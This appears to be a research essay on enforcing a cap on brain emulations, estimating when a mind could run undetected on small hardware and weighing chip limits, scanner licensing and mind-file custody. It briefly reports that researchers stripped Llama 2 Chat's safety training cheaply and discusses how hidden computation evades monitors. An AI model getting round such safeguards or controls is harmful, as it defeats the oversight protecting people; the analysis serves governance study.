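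Figures in Schons's essay can be used to estimate roughly when every neuron in a human brain could be recorded. In the 1980s, electrodes could sample about five cells 200 times a second. Optical methods now sample a million cells 20 times a second, which is 20,000 times as much data. Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would require roughly another 860,000-fold increase. At the same pace, that would take about 55 years, until around 2080, which is later than every date for running the minimum mind on a laptop. An emulation may not need anything close to a complete recording, and living human brains can't safely hold that much equipment anyway, but the comparison shows that the computing hardware could easily be ready first.

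Mapping could become much faster and cheaper. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, with human proofreading alone costing $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons thinks new methods could do it in about five years for $100 million. These methods swell the tissue so that light microscopes can image it, label neurons in distinct colours, and use AI to correct tracing errors. If he is right, the expected cost fell at least 70-fold in about two years, much faster than any trend in memory. But his figure is the projected cost of a plan, and the human brain is over 1,000 times larger than a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent larval zebrafish maps cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

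The required level of detail also affects whether hardware, scanning or neuroscience arrives last. For simple neurons, the largest clusters may already be big enough, since 100,000 H100s have 8 petabytes of memory, although the links between them might be too slow. Electrophysiology at 10^22 FLOP/s would require 10 million H100s. Sandberg's model centres on electrophysiology, which is largely why hardware arrives last in 56% of its main scenarios. If he had centred it on spiking networks, scanning and neuroscience would have come last far more often.

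### How small the first emulation might be

Suppose simple neurons are enough, but the scan and the models aren't ready until 2064, the median year in Sandberg's model. If memory per chip doubles every four years, one mind would then need two chips, or five or six powerful laptops. A cluster with 100,000 chips could hold 50,000 copies on the first day. No single mind would ever have needed a large, conspicuous installation, so inspectors would have had no easy cases to learn from. If the scan and models were ready in 2045 instead, the first mind would need about 54 chips at the same rate of memory growth, or two if memory doubled every two years.

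Sandberg measures this effect as the number of emulations that $1 million could run when the first one arrives. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the number is between 0.001 and 1. If scanning or neuroscience is last, it is often up to 1,000 and sometimes far higher. At 500 emulations per $1 million, each mind would fit on a $2,000 machine from the start. His largest numbers are in the billions or higher, but they depend on those impossible hardware curves.

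The order also affects how much warning a society gets. If hardware comes last, researchers will probably emulate small animals for years while they wait for machines big enough for a person, so legislators will have warning. A breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, after decades of little apparent progress when nobody thought the field worth monitoring. Sandberg thinks that if scanning comes last, a few scanned brains might serve as templates for very many emulations. That would help a registrar, who would have few mind files to recognise, but a single stolen file could also supply many of the hidden copies.

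The argument against a small first emulation is that its builders would have good reasons to use more hardware than necessary. They won't know which biological details matter, so they will probably include any that might. At the 2007 workshop, two attendees thought the first emulations might have to track proteins, even though later ones could be simpler. Research software is also inefficient. Feng and colleagues' human-sized simulation, for example, used about 1% of its machine's peak speed. A team with a large computer and a first chance at a human emulation would have little reason to spend years making the program fit on a smaller computer.

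This argument is convincing for the first emulation, but it probably gives inspectors only a little extra time. Once a detailed emulation works, its developers can remove one kind of detail at a time and check whether the mind still behaves the same. Going from electrophysiology to a spiking network would cut the processing 10,000-fold, which is equivalent to 27 years of improvement in AI chips at 40% a year. Developers might achieve that reduction within a few years, since they would have a strong incentive to lower hosting costs. The memory requirement would hardly change. The footprint could therefore shrink quickly until memory becomes the limit, and then shrink at the much slower pace of improvement in memory chips.

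## How the physical signs of a hidden mind fade as its hardware shrinks

Inspectors outside a building can find out how much electricity it uses, how much heat leaves it, what cooling equipment it has, what hardware its owner bought and how much data crosses its network connection. Most of these depend on the power the hardware draws. Inspectors can't tell from outside how many FLOP/s the computers perform, so the estimates for one mind have to be converted into watts.

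### From operations per second to watts

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 700 watts, and the second column of the table uses that ratio to convert each processing estimate into chip power. The third column gives the power of the whole site. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for measuring data centres, other computing equipment typically brings the total to 1.74 times the power of the chips. Cooling and other losses multiply that by up to about 1.4, so a site can draw roughly 2.4 times as much power as its chips.

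| What one mind needs | Chips alone | Whole site | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50-watt laptop | 50 W | 50 W | A laptop in heavy use |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 0.7 kW | 1.7 kW | One or two US households, at about 1 kW each on average |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 0.7 MW | 1.7 MW | A medium-sized factory |
| 500 terabytes of an H100's fast memory | 4 MW | 10 MW | A large factory |
| 10^22 FLOP/s | 7 GW | 17 GW | The output of about 17 large nuclear reactors |

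The 1.7 kW row leaves out memory and applies only if the simulation can use the H100's matrix units. Without those units, the chips needed for the arithmetic alone would draw about 10 kW. One mind would also fill the memory of about 6,000 H100s. The 10 MW row, which is for chips running at full power, is therefore a better guide to the smallest real-time mind on those chips. For comparison with the processing rows, Sandberg gives 10^18 as the median of the estimates AI Impacts had collected by 2015.

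### How many minds fit below a threshold

If T is the detection threshold and f is the power that one mind draws, the number of minds a site can hide is

N = T / f

rounded down. Suppose inspectors reliably find any site that draws more than 100 kW. At 1 MW per mind, even one mind draws ten times the threshold, so the site can hide none. At 1 kW it can hide 100, and at 50 watts it can hide 2,000.

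The first mind can hide once its power use falls to 100 kW, which is still as much as 2,000 laptops use. Reaching that level from 1 MW takes a tenfold improvement in efficiency, while fitting a mind into a 50-watt laptop takes a 20,000-fold one. If computing per watt grows by 23% to 40% a year, as it has for chips, the first mind could hide after 7 to 11 years, and a mind would fit into a laptop 23 to 37 years after that. Most of the ability to detect a mind is therefore lost while it still needs a rack or a cupboard full of machines.

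After that, each halving of the footprint doubles the number of minds a site can hide, unless inspectors halve their threshold too. To be sure of finding a lone mind that runs on 50 watts, they would need a threshold of 50 watts or less, which is about the average power of a refrigerator.

The formula applies to a single site, but wages and votes depend on the total number of minds across all sites. A thousand sites, each just below the 100 kW threshold, could hide 100,000 minds at 1 kW each. A threshold that would protect wages fairly well might still leave many captives undetected.

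In practice, the chance of detection rises gradually with size and depends on the surroundings. An extra 100 kW would be obvious in a house but not in a steelworks. T is best understood as the amount of power that can go unexplained at a particular place.

### Where each sign stops standing out

A site drawing 100 MW of electricity usually needs its own substation, and the grid operator has to plan for it. At 1 to 10 MW, the utility knows about every customer that size, but thousands of factories and hospitals use as much, so inspectors would have to find out what each one uses the power for. At 100 kW, the mind uses about as much as a supermarket, which would stand out only on a residential street. An electric car charger draws around 7 kW and an air conditioner about 3 kW, so below a few kilowatts the mind no longer stands out even in a home.

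A mind that never sleeps draws power at an unusually steady rate. An hourly meter could show an extra 1 kW running all night, since that would double the average American household's use. An extra 50 watts would add about 5%, which is less than the change in use caused by the weather from one week to the next.

A computer's heat is harder to measure from outside than its electricity use, because sunlight warms the walls and a house in winter can lose 5 to 10 kW of heating through them. A mind drawing 1 kW gives off less heat than many portable heaters, and one drawing 50 watts gives off about half as much as a person sitting still. As the hardware shrinks, heat therefore stops being a useful sign in a home at several kilowatts, probably somewhat before electricity use does.

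**Cooling.** Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* names cooling as a key reason large data centres are easy to find, because their chillers are too big to hide. At 1 to 10 MW, the equipment looks much like the cooling units on a shopping centre's roof. A home air conditioner can remove about 10 kW of heat, so a mind that draws less than that needs no unusual equipment, and one that draws 1 kW needs no special cooling.

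**Purchases.** Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including the building. At that rate, the hardware and building for the 10 MW mind would cost about $280 million, and relatively few buyers spend that much on chips. A mind needing 10^15 FLOP/s would cost about $46,000 if memory were no obstacle, which many small firms spend on equipment. That figure is less certain, because a cost model for huge sites may not suit a single server. Once a mind fits in a laptop, its hardware is one of the hundreds of millions of computers that people buy every year or two.

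**Network traffic.** The enormous flow of spikes stays inside the building, and only what the mind exchanges with the outside world crosses the network connection. A mind with an office job might use as much data as one person on video calls, and a captive who talks to nobody outside might use none. This sign is therefore weak at every size of hardware, except when the mind file is delivered over the network. Sending 500 terabytes at one gigabit a second takes 46 days, and an ordinary household would take decades to use that much data.

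### Finding data centres from above

Epoch AI finds most AI data centres through company announcements, news reports and other databases, then measures them with satellite images and building permits. Its analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, because a warehouse of the same size seldom has all of them. In one search, they knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those of an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

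Observers can also estimate power from the cooling equipment. One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI used these to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit document. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 237 MW of computing equipment, with the processing power of 199,000 H100s.

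Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. This may be optimistic, because its analysts adjusted the cooling model using some of the same data they checked it against. They have also made larger mistakes, such as mistaking air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which led to an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside.

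Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Part of the rest is missing because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites and on the United States, but it also acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could escape notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city centres and have no clear visual signature.

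A mind that needed 17 GW could hardly escape notice. But if satellites can detect only sites that draw more than 50 MW, a site could run five 10 MW minds undetected, so satellites would probably miss a single mind even on 2026 hardware. At 1.7 kW per mind, the same site could run about 29,000.

Legal data centres pose a different problem because their locations are already known. If the true power capacity of Google's Omaha site were 1.4 times the estimate, the site would have 95 MW more computing equipment than outsiders thought. That is enough to run 13 minds that each need 6,000 H100s, or about 78,000 that each need one. Outside observers cannot rule out unlicensed minds running on uncounted equipment, or on the equipment already counted.

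Researchers disagree about how useful satellite images are. As the Federation of American Scientists reports, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number, type or power use of the chips in a building. The Federation accepts that satellites can't see the chips, but its own study found construction that did not match company announcements. Images are therefore good for checking declared sites, but they are much less tested on secret ones, since the companies in these studies publicise their buildings and apply for permits. A government could do better than either group by also using utility records and site visits.

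### Illegal mining and electricity records

Cryptocurrency miners run specialised computers day and night, often in ordinary buildings, so their hardware is physically quite similar to a hidden mind's. Many of them steal electricity, which gives utilities a reason to look for them. Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025) reports that Malaysian authorities found 13,827 premises using power illegally to mine bitcoin between 2020 and August 2025. The national utility lost RM4.57 billion (more than $1 billion, according to DW), or about RM330,000 per site.

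*Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that officials seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, an average of 25 a raid. A modern mining machine draws roughly 3.5 kW, so the machines seized in an average raid would together draw nearly 90 kW.

Cryptocurrency mining cases in Russia give a rough idea of the detection threshold. Mail.ru's *Житель Минусинска похитил электроэнергии на 1,8 млн на майнинг-ферме* reports that a utility in Minusinsk, a town in Siberia, noticed abnormal losses on one of its lines, and inspectors traced them to 41 machines on a 150 kW connection. A raid in the resort of Anapa found about 300 machines. Mail.ru's *В Анапе выявили подпольную майнинг-ферму* puts their unmetered use at more than 24 million kilowatt-hours, as much as a 1 MW site uses in nearly three years. Ишшуев (2026), in *Майнинг-ферму рядом с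 Зеленоградом нашли по аномальному расходу электричества*, reports that unusually high consumption led police to 11 machines in a village garage near Moscow. Those would have drawn about 40 kW.

Utilities have missed smaller installations. Six mining machines in the Siberian town of Ilansky ran from November 2025 until March 2026, when firefighters found them while putting out a fire that their wiring had probably caused. The utility estimated that they used 97,000 kilowatt-hours, an average of about 30 kW (Mail.ru, *В Красноярском крае незаконная криптоферма сгорела, не успев принести прибыль майнеру*). In the Kemerovo region, utility staff found 39 machines in a trailer. Police found nine more in two homes only when they searched the suspects' addresses, though those machines may not have been running (Потапова, 2026, *В Кузбассе прикрыли незаконную криптоферму*).

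These cases fit a detection threshold of a few tens of kilowatts. They are weak evidence for an exact figure, because an unknown number of miners are never caught and so don't appear in the news. Still, a threshold of 40 kW is more than 1,000 times lower than the smallest load satellites can detect. A 10 MW mind would be easy to detect at that threshold, but a site could hide 23 minds at 1.7 kW each, or 800 at 50 watts.

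The comparison holds only if the operator of a hidden mind also steals power. A utility detects theft by comparing the electricity that enters a line with what its customers' meters record. A clipping on the website of the Malaysian utility TNB describes a trial of meters on local transformers for this purpose. A customer who pays for all the power they use creates no gap between the two readings. Miners steal because electricity is one of their largest costs. The bill would matter much less to someone profiting from a stolen mind under a cap, and perhaps not at all to a captor with other motives.

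### Cannabis lamps and the limit on thermal imaging

Police have also used heat and electricity use to find people growing cannabis indoors, often in private homes. The best-known American case is *Kyllo v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2001. William Elliott, a federal agent, suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing cannabis in his home in Florence, Oregon. At 3:20 one morning in January 1992, Elliott and a colleague used a thermal imager to scan the building from a car. The garage roof and one side wall were hotter than the rest of the home and much warmer than the neighbouring homes. A judge issued a warrant based on the scan, tips from informants and Kyllo's utility bills, and agents found more than 100 plants.

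The lamps for that many plants probably drew at least several kilowatts. The scan worked at that scale because the heat came from a small part of the building and the agents already suspected Kyllo. The scan could not show what produced the heat. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that such a device might just as well reveal when someone takes a nightly sauna.

The court ruled five to four that the scan was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. The government presumptively needs a warrant when it uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could otherwise learn only by entering. The government had argued that the imager detected only heat from the outside of the house and revealed nothing intimate. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that a powerful microphone also picks up only the sound that leaves a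 house, and that in a home "all details are intimate details".

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought heat enters the public domain once it leaves a building, since anyone can see snow melting faster on one roof than another. He also objected that the majority's rule would require a warrant for a sensor that detected only crime, even though the court had allowed drug-sniffing dogs without one. If he read the rule correctly, officers would need a warrant to point a device at a home even if it reacted only to unlicensed minds.

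The protection may weaken as thermal cameras spread. Stevens called it perverse that people would lose their privacy just as intrusive devices became common. He noted that half a dozen national companies already rented the imager to anyone. Thermal cameras that plug into a phone are now ordinary consumer goods, so a court might decide the case differently today.

The ruling concerns American homes, which the majority distinguished from industrial sites, where the Court had allowed aerial photography. It therefore matters little while a mind needs as much power as a factory, and most when the hardware fits in a house but still draws enough power to warm the walls. At that stage, officers would need other evidence to get a warrant for a scan. Below about a kilowatt per mind, a scan would seldom show anything useful.

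Legal limits have also restricted the use of electricity records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says the public utility in Sacramento, California, searched all its customers' records for a decade and gave police more than 33,000 tips about homes with high consumption. The threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 (an average of 9.6 kW) to 2,800 (3.8 kW). The utility's analysts admitted that a large house, an air conditioner or a heat pump could also use that much.

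An average household using 1 kW could run 12 extra single-chip machines of 0.7 kW each without reaching the 2014 threshold, or four without reaching the later one. With laptop-sized machines of 50 watts each, it could run 171 or 56. Lowering the threshold therefore cut the number of minds a home could hide to about a third, while moving from single-chip minds to laptop-sized ones would multiply that number by about 14.

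A low threshold also produces many false alarms. Suppose ten homes in a million hide a mind, and 1% of the others use enough power to look suspicious. Even if police found all ten minds, they would also visit about 10,000 innocent homes, or 1,000 for each mind found.

A county judge in California has since ended the Sacramento programme. The judge found that it broke a state privacy law that bars disclosing residents' electricity data, with narrow exceptions, according to EFF, which represented the plaintiffs. A society might allow a wider exception to search for captive minds than to search for cannabis, but it would have to accept that most of the households it flagged had done nothing wrong.

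### Television licences and single household devices

British television licensing is the closest of these cases to a search for laptop-sized minds. A television uses roughly as much power as a laptop, and people can also watch on a laptop or phone. The law requires a licence to watch live television or anything on the BBC's iPlayer service, on any device. So inspectors can't settle a case by showing that a household has a suitable device, just as showing that a computer has enough memory wouldn't prove that it runs a mind.

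TV licence enforcement starts with a list of addresses that have no licence. Officers visit those that don't respond to letters. In the year to March 2026, the equivalent of 221 full-time officers made 1,843,000 visits, according to the BBC's *Television Licence Fee Trust Statement* (2026). The BBC estimates that 11.93% of the places that needed a licence didn't have one, at a cost of about £525 million. At £174.50 a licence, that is roughly three million evaders. Courts convicted 16,489 people in 2025, or about one for every 180 evaders.

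Asking people whether they need a TV licence doesn't separate the evaders from everyone else. By March 2026, people at 3.7 million addresses had declared that they didn't need one, but the BBC's research suggests that around half of those who declare this still watch programmes that require a licence. The BBC also says enforcement is getting harder because fewer people engage with its officers on the doorstep.

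The comparison makes detection look less effective than it would be for a serious crime. The maximum fine for watching television without a licence is £1,000, and the BBC would often rather sell an evader a licence than prosecute. Police looking for a captive would have stronger search powers and more staff for each suspect. Most British households that need a licence buy one, so a low chance of conviction doesn't necessarily lead to mass evasion.

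In another way, the comparison makes detection look better than it would be. The BBC can estimate how many evaders it misses because it measures viewing in a research panel of 7,000 households and compares the results with the number of licences. Someone holding a stolen mind would not join a survey about it, so a government would have trouble estimating how many hidden minds it had missed. A year in which inspectors found none could mean either that people were obeying the cap or that the minds had become too small to find.

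## Which controls still work when a mind fits in a laptop

A mind on a laptop draws too little power for inspectors to notice from outside. But a hidden mind's operator also needs a brain scan, emulation software and a copy of the mind file, and has to sell what the mind produces to make money from it. A government could try to control any of these, so a small footprint doesn't by itself make a cap unenforceable. Nobody has tried such controls on emulations. The closest detailed model is a set of rules that researchers have proposed for AI hardware.

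### Why rules on AI chips stop short of laptops

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can regulate large AI systems through their chips. The systems need thousands of chips in conspicuous buildings. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, very few companies can make the best chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the large majority, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

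Sastry and colleagues focus mainly on AI development. Training a leading model takes a huge cluster, but running one finished copy takes so little hardware that they call it "extremely difficult" to find the computer. A hidden emulation is a finished copy in the same sense. Sastry and colleagues also advise against regulating consumer hardware. They estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were data-centre AI chips, so rules on those chips barely affect ordinary users. A rule aimed at laptop-sized minds would also have to cover ordinary computers.

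*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper computing. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better system, which keeps the biggest spenders ahead. Governments that watch those spenders should therefore see dangerous new abilities before they spread.

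The biggest spenders lose much of their lead once performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits. Running one mind at human speed is also a fixed target. A rich company can run more minds, or faster ones, but a mind held captive on a laptop is no less captive than one in a data centre. For a cap on single minds, only the access effect matters, meaning that more people can run a mind as the hardware requirements fall. Monitoring the largest operators therefore helps only until smaller ones can run a mind too.

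The earlier emulation arrives, the more hardware the first emulation would need, and the more time a government would have to set up other controls before minds fit on laptops. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also conclude that emulation is probably safer sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual.

### Applying a 16-chip limit to minds

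The most detailed draft rules come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries declare and monitor every cluster of AI chips with more processing power or more fast memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. The table compares this limit with what one mind needs to run in real time.

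| Requirement | Limit | One mind | Minds within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing, simple neurons | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s | about 16 |
| Processing, working figure for a person | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1/63 of one |
| Memory, compressed addresses | 1.28 TB | 250 TB | 1/195 of one |
| Memory, full addresses | 1.28 TB | 500 TB | 1/390 of one |

A limit on processing alone might allow 16 minds or none, depending on how much detail their neurons need. The memory limit, which Scher and colleagues added to stop people from splitting an illegal training run across small clusters, wouldn't allow even one. A rule for minds should count memory because estimates of how much a mind needs vary much less with biological detail, and software can't reduce that amount as easily.

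However, the draft counts only memory attached to AI chips, so a server that ran a mind slowly from solid-state drives could stay within the limit. The rule would also have to count storage to catch such a server, but many ordinary businesses own 500 terabytes of storage.

Slowness also matters less to someone running a mind than to someone training an AI. Reaching the draft's prohibited level of training on 16 H100s would take about two years, and an unfinished training run is of limited use. An emulation is a mind as soon as it starts running, even if it runs slowly. The limit would keep hidden minds from competing for most jobs, but it wouldn't stop someone from holding them captive.

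Ordinary machines will also outgrow the limit. If memory grows at the rates used earlier to estimate when a laptop could hold a mind, a powerful laptop will reach 1.28 terabytes between about 2033 and 2039. Regulators could raise the limit to 50 terabytes, roughly the smallest size a mind might shrink to through merging and pruning. But laptops would reach that between about 2043 and 2060, and after that no memory limit could separate computers that can hold a mind from those that can't.

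Scher and colleagues face a similar problem with AI. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation training needs, so the limit would have to keep falling until it covered home computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they say it is "certainly not morally desirable" to try.

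They propose restricting research that makes AI training more efficient. A similar ban for emulation would cover research on compressing minds, and it might be enforceable for a while because the field is so small. But memory chips would keep improving for other reasons. If compression could otherwise cut the memory a mind needs tenfold, a completely successful ban would delay the first laptop that can hold a mind by only about 7 to 13 years.

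### Limits built into the computer

A government could require manufacturers to build the limit into computers, instead of searching for the computers itself. Sastry and colleagues describe a small extra processor on each chip that holds a digitally signed licence. A regulator renews the licence periodically, and the chip slows down or stops if it doesn't have a valid one. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes hardware that reports to an international agency how much computation it does. The agency could lower the permitted amount as algorithms improve.

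A simpler control limits the links between chips. Each chip could exchange data at full speed with an approved group but only slowly with any chip outside it. This would work well for restricting emulation while a mind needs thousands of chips. Groups of 16 would block real-time minds until 16 chips could hold one. If memory per chip doubles every two to four years, that would happen between about 2039 and 2052.

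On a laptop, the processor would have to detect that it was running an emulated mind. Counting operations wouldn't be enough, because games and AI assistants also use a lot of computing power. Checking for registered mind files would miss one that someone had compressed, edited or encrypted. The processor might monitor for the steady, scattered memory reads of a spiking network, but an operator could disguise those, and some legal programs might produce the same pattern.

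Old hardware is less of a problem for controlling emulated minds than for controlling AI. AI chips without built-in limits are already in use and can train capable models. Old laptops are far too small to hold a mind, so if every new machine had a built-in limit before memory grew large enough to hold one, someone avoiding the limit would have to link hundreds or thousands of old laptops. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand skilled attackers who fear being caught would take two to five years to develop, though as of November 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Most forecasts of when a laptop could hold a mind leave enough time for this work.

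A data-centre operator has to expect inspectors, but someone with the machine at home can spend years attacking its chip in private, and a method that works on one chip may work on every copy of the design. The controls also create a new danger, because criminals, a hostile AI or an abusive government could use a remote off-switch to disable computers. Sastry and colleagues warn of this and would consider such a switch only where the expected harm is extreme. Putting one in every laptop would give a government power over nearly everything its citizens do with computers.

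### Controlling scans and software

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that scanning a human brain "will always be a large physical undertaking". If so, scanning will keep the properties that make AI chips governable, even after the hardware that runs minds loses them. A government could license scanning centres, inspect their microscopes and require proof of each person's consent. Even much smaller centres would still need human brains, which investigators could usually trace through hospitals and relatives.

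Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, a scarce material that governments track to limit nuclear weapons. The comparison fits brain-scanning equipment reasonably well, but not the mind files it produces, because a thief can make a million copies of one stolen file, which isn't possible with uranium. Licensing scanners protects people who haven't been scanned, but not someone whose file has already leaked.

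A stolen scan is useless without software that turns its data into working neurons. But the same software could run any number of minds, so any captor could use it after a single leak. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Safeguards written into the software would also be weak. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's AI model Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. They could do this because Meta had published the model's parameters.

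Secrecy about the software may also make emulation more dangerous. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that open methods are safer if people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, and may be more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour open research and free software. If they are right, a government that kept emulators secret to enforce a cap would make emulation somewhat less safe in other ways, and the secret probably wouldn't last. Licensing scanners has a better chance of working because it controls machines rather than knowledge.

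### Guarding the mind files

The most promising control is to keep unauthorized people from obtaining mind files. A custodian could encrypt each file and run it only on guarded machines. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that start a job only when several parties have signed it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. For a mind, the signatories could include a regulator, the custodian, and the person whose brain was emulated or someone that person chose.

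A large memory footprint makes a mind slower to steal over a network. A vault could limit its only outgoing connection to 10 megabits a second, which is enough for a few video calls and would still let its minds talk and work. A thief would then need nearly 13 years to send out a 500-terabyte file. Compressing the file to 50 terabytes first would cut that to 15 months, which might still be long enough for guards to notice.

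An employee could steal a mind quickly, because the drives that hold it would fit in a suitcase. Sastry and colleagues already expect hackers or insiders to steal AI models that companies mean to keep private. Each licensed host has to decrypt the minds it runs, so each one adds a place where a file can leak. After a leak, no one can be sure of having destroyed every copy.

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the danger of emulation depends on the same contest between attackers and defenders. If owners can enforce their property rights over processor time, emulation seems comparatively safe, but if processor time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states. Easy theft would remove another of a cap's safeguards, because a captor could run a stolen mind on strangers' computers, and police who traced it would find only an innocent owner.

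They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the first emulations would then be more numerous. But more emulations could mean more files to guard. A custodian could give exceptional protection to each of ten files, but would have to rely on routine security for ten million.

### Informants and the mind's own contacts

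Scher and colleagues want to pay and protect whistleblowers, and to interview people with the skills to break the rules. How well this works depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose each one has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With n people, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 64% for a data centre with 50 informed staff and 2% for a captor with one confidant. A captor who tells nobody faces no such risk. Informants, like electricity records, therefore become less useful as the hardware shrinks and fewer people need to know about it.

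A captor who buys a stolen mind can also be exposed through the seller. Police could pose as buyers or sellers, and a seller under arrest might name customers. Informants in this trade would probably be more useful than neighbours who might report a laptop.

A hidden mind that does work has to deliver it to someone. Tax officials could ask how one person does three full-time jobs, and employers could require proof that a remote worker holds a licence. But an operator could pass the work off as their own or as that of a legal AI system. Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions of AI systems with mind-like traits by the early 2030s, and billions by 2050. These are not emulations, but a few thousand illegal emulations would be hard to pick out among so many legal digital workers.

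A captive could try to call for help, but the captor controls everything that enters and leaves the machine. The captor could also save the mind's state each morning and restore it after any escape attempt, so the mind would never learn from its failures. A captive with no outside contact gives investigators nothing to follow, so monitoring contact does almost nothing for a captive whose owner wants only a victim. It does help protect wages, because emulated workers compete with others only when their work is sold.

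### What searching homes would cost

If all these controls failed, the government could still search people's computers. Sastry and colleagues point out that computers now play a part in people's health, politics and private lives, so monitoring almost any computation could reveal something sensitive. They cite Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard among those who worry about privacy and civil liberties even when a government monitors only AI development.

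The best-known argument for surveillance on that scale is in Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom imagines an invention that would let almost any small group cause mass destruction, and argues that civilisation might then survive only with extremely effective policing. In one version, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He recognises that a government with such powers could become tyrannical.

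His argument applies poorly to hidden minds because it depends on a single violation being able to devastate civilisation. Holding a mind captive on a laptop, however terrible for the captive, threatens nobody else. Sastry and colleagues reserve preventive controls on computing for harms too large to compensate for afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security. Governments don't inspect every cellar, even though kidnappers can hold people in them.

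A kidnapping usually leaves someone missing, but if a captor runs a stolen copy, the original may be at home with their family, and nobody has a reason to call the police. This is the best reason to search for captive minds more actively than for captive humans. It supports giving police wide powers once they know a file has leaked or been sold, but not routinely searching every home.

Monitoring would intrude less on privacy if hardware reported only whether a computation obeyed the rules. Sastry and colleagues suggest that future hardware might do this by sending a regulator a single bit. With one false alarm a year for every million machines, police in a country with 300 million computers would visit about 300 innocent owners a year. That may be tolerable, but the check works only on machines whose owners leave it in place. To catch the others, the state would have to outlaw computers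 without the check and search for them, and they would be as hard to find as the hidden minds because they are just as small.

### Whether one hidden mind defeats a cap

A cap on emulated minds can still protect wages if a few minds are hidden. To add 1% to a workforce of 170 million, operators would need 1.7 million minds running at human speed. If one company ran them all at 50 watts each, it would draw 85 megawatts and have a huge number of customers, so smaller hardware wouldn't hide it. The greater threat is 1.7 million households each running one. Television licence evasion in Britain shows that people can break a rule on that scale when many of them think the offence is minor.

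Votes are easier to protect because a hidden mind must register before it can vote. Officials who check each voter's identity can refuse unlicensed copies without finding the computers they run on. Hidden minds could still write political messages, but so could legal AI systems.

If the cap is meant to prevent abuse, missing even one hidden mind can allow a grave wrong. Enforcement can still deter some captors and rescue some victims, just as laws against kidnapping do even though some cases go unsolved. But emulation removes a limit on how much harm one criminal can do. A captor with a single file can restart the same person after every death or give copies to others, and each copy can suffer separately.

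For this purpose, guarding mind files matters far more than finding computers, but its effectiveness depends on future computer security, which nobody can yet predict. Gizmodo reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger took a stricter view in 2003, arguing that developing conscious software that can suffer would be deeply unethical. A society that agreed with him, or that wouldn't accept even one captive emulation, would have to forbid human emulation before anyone made the first mind file.
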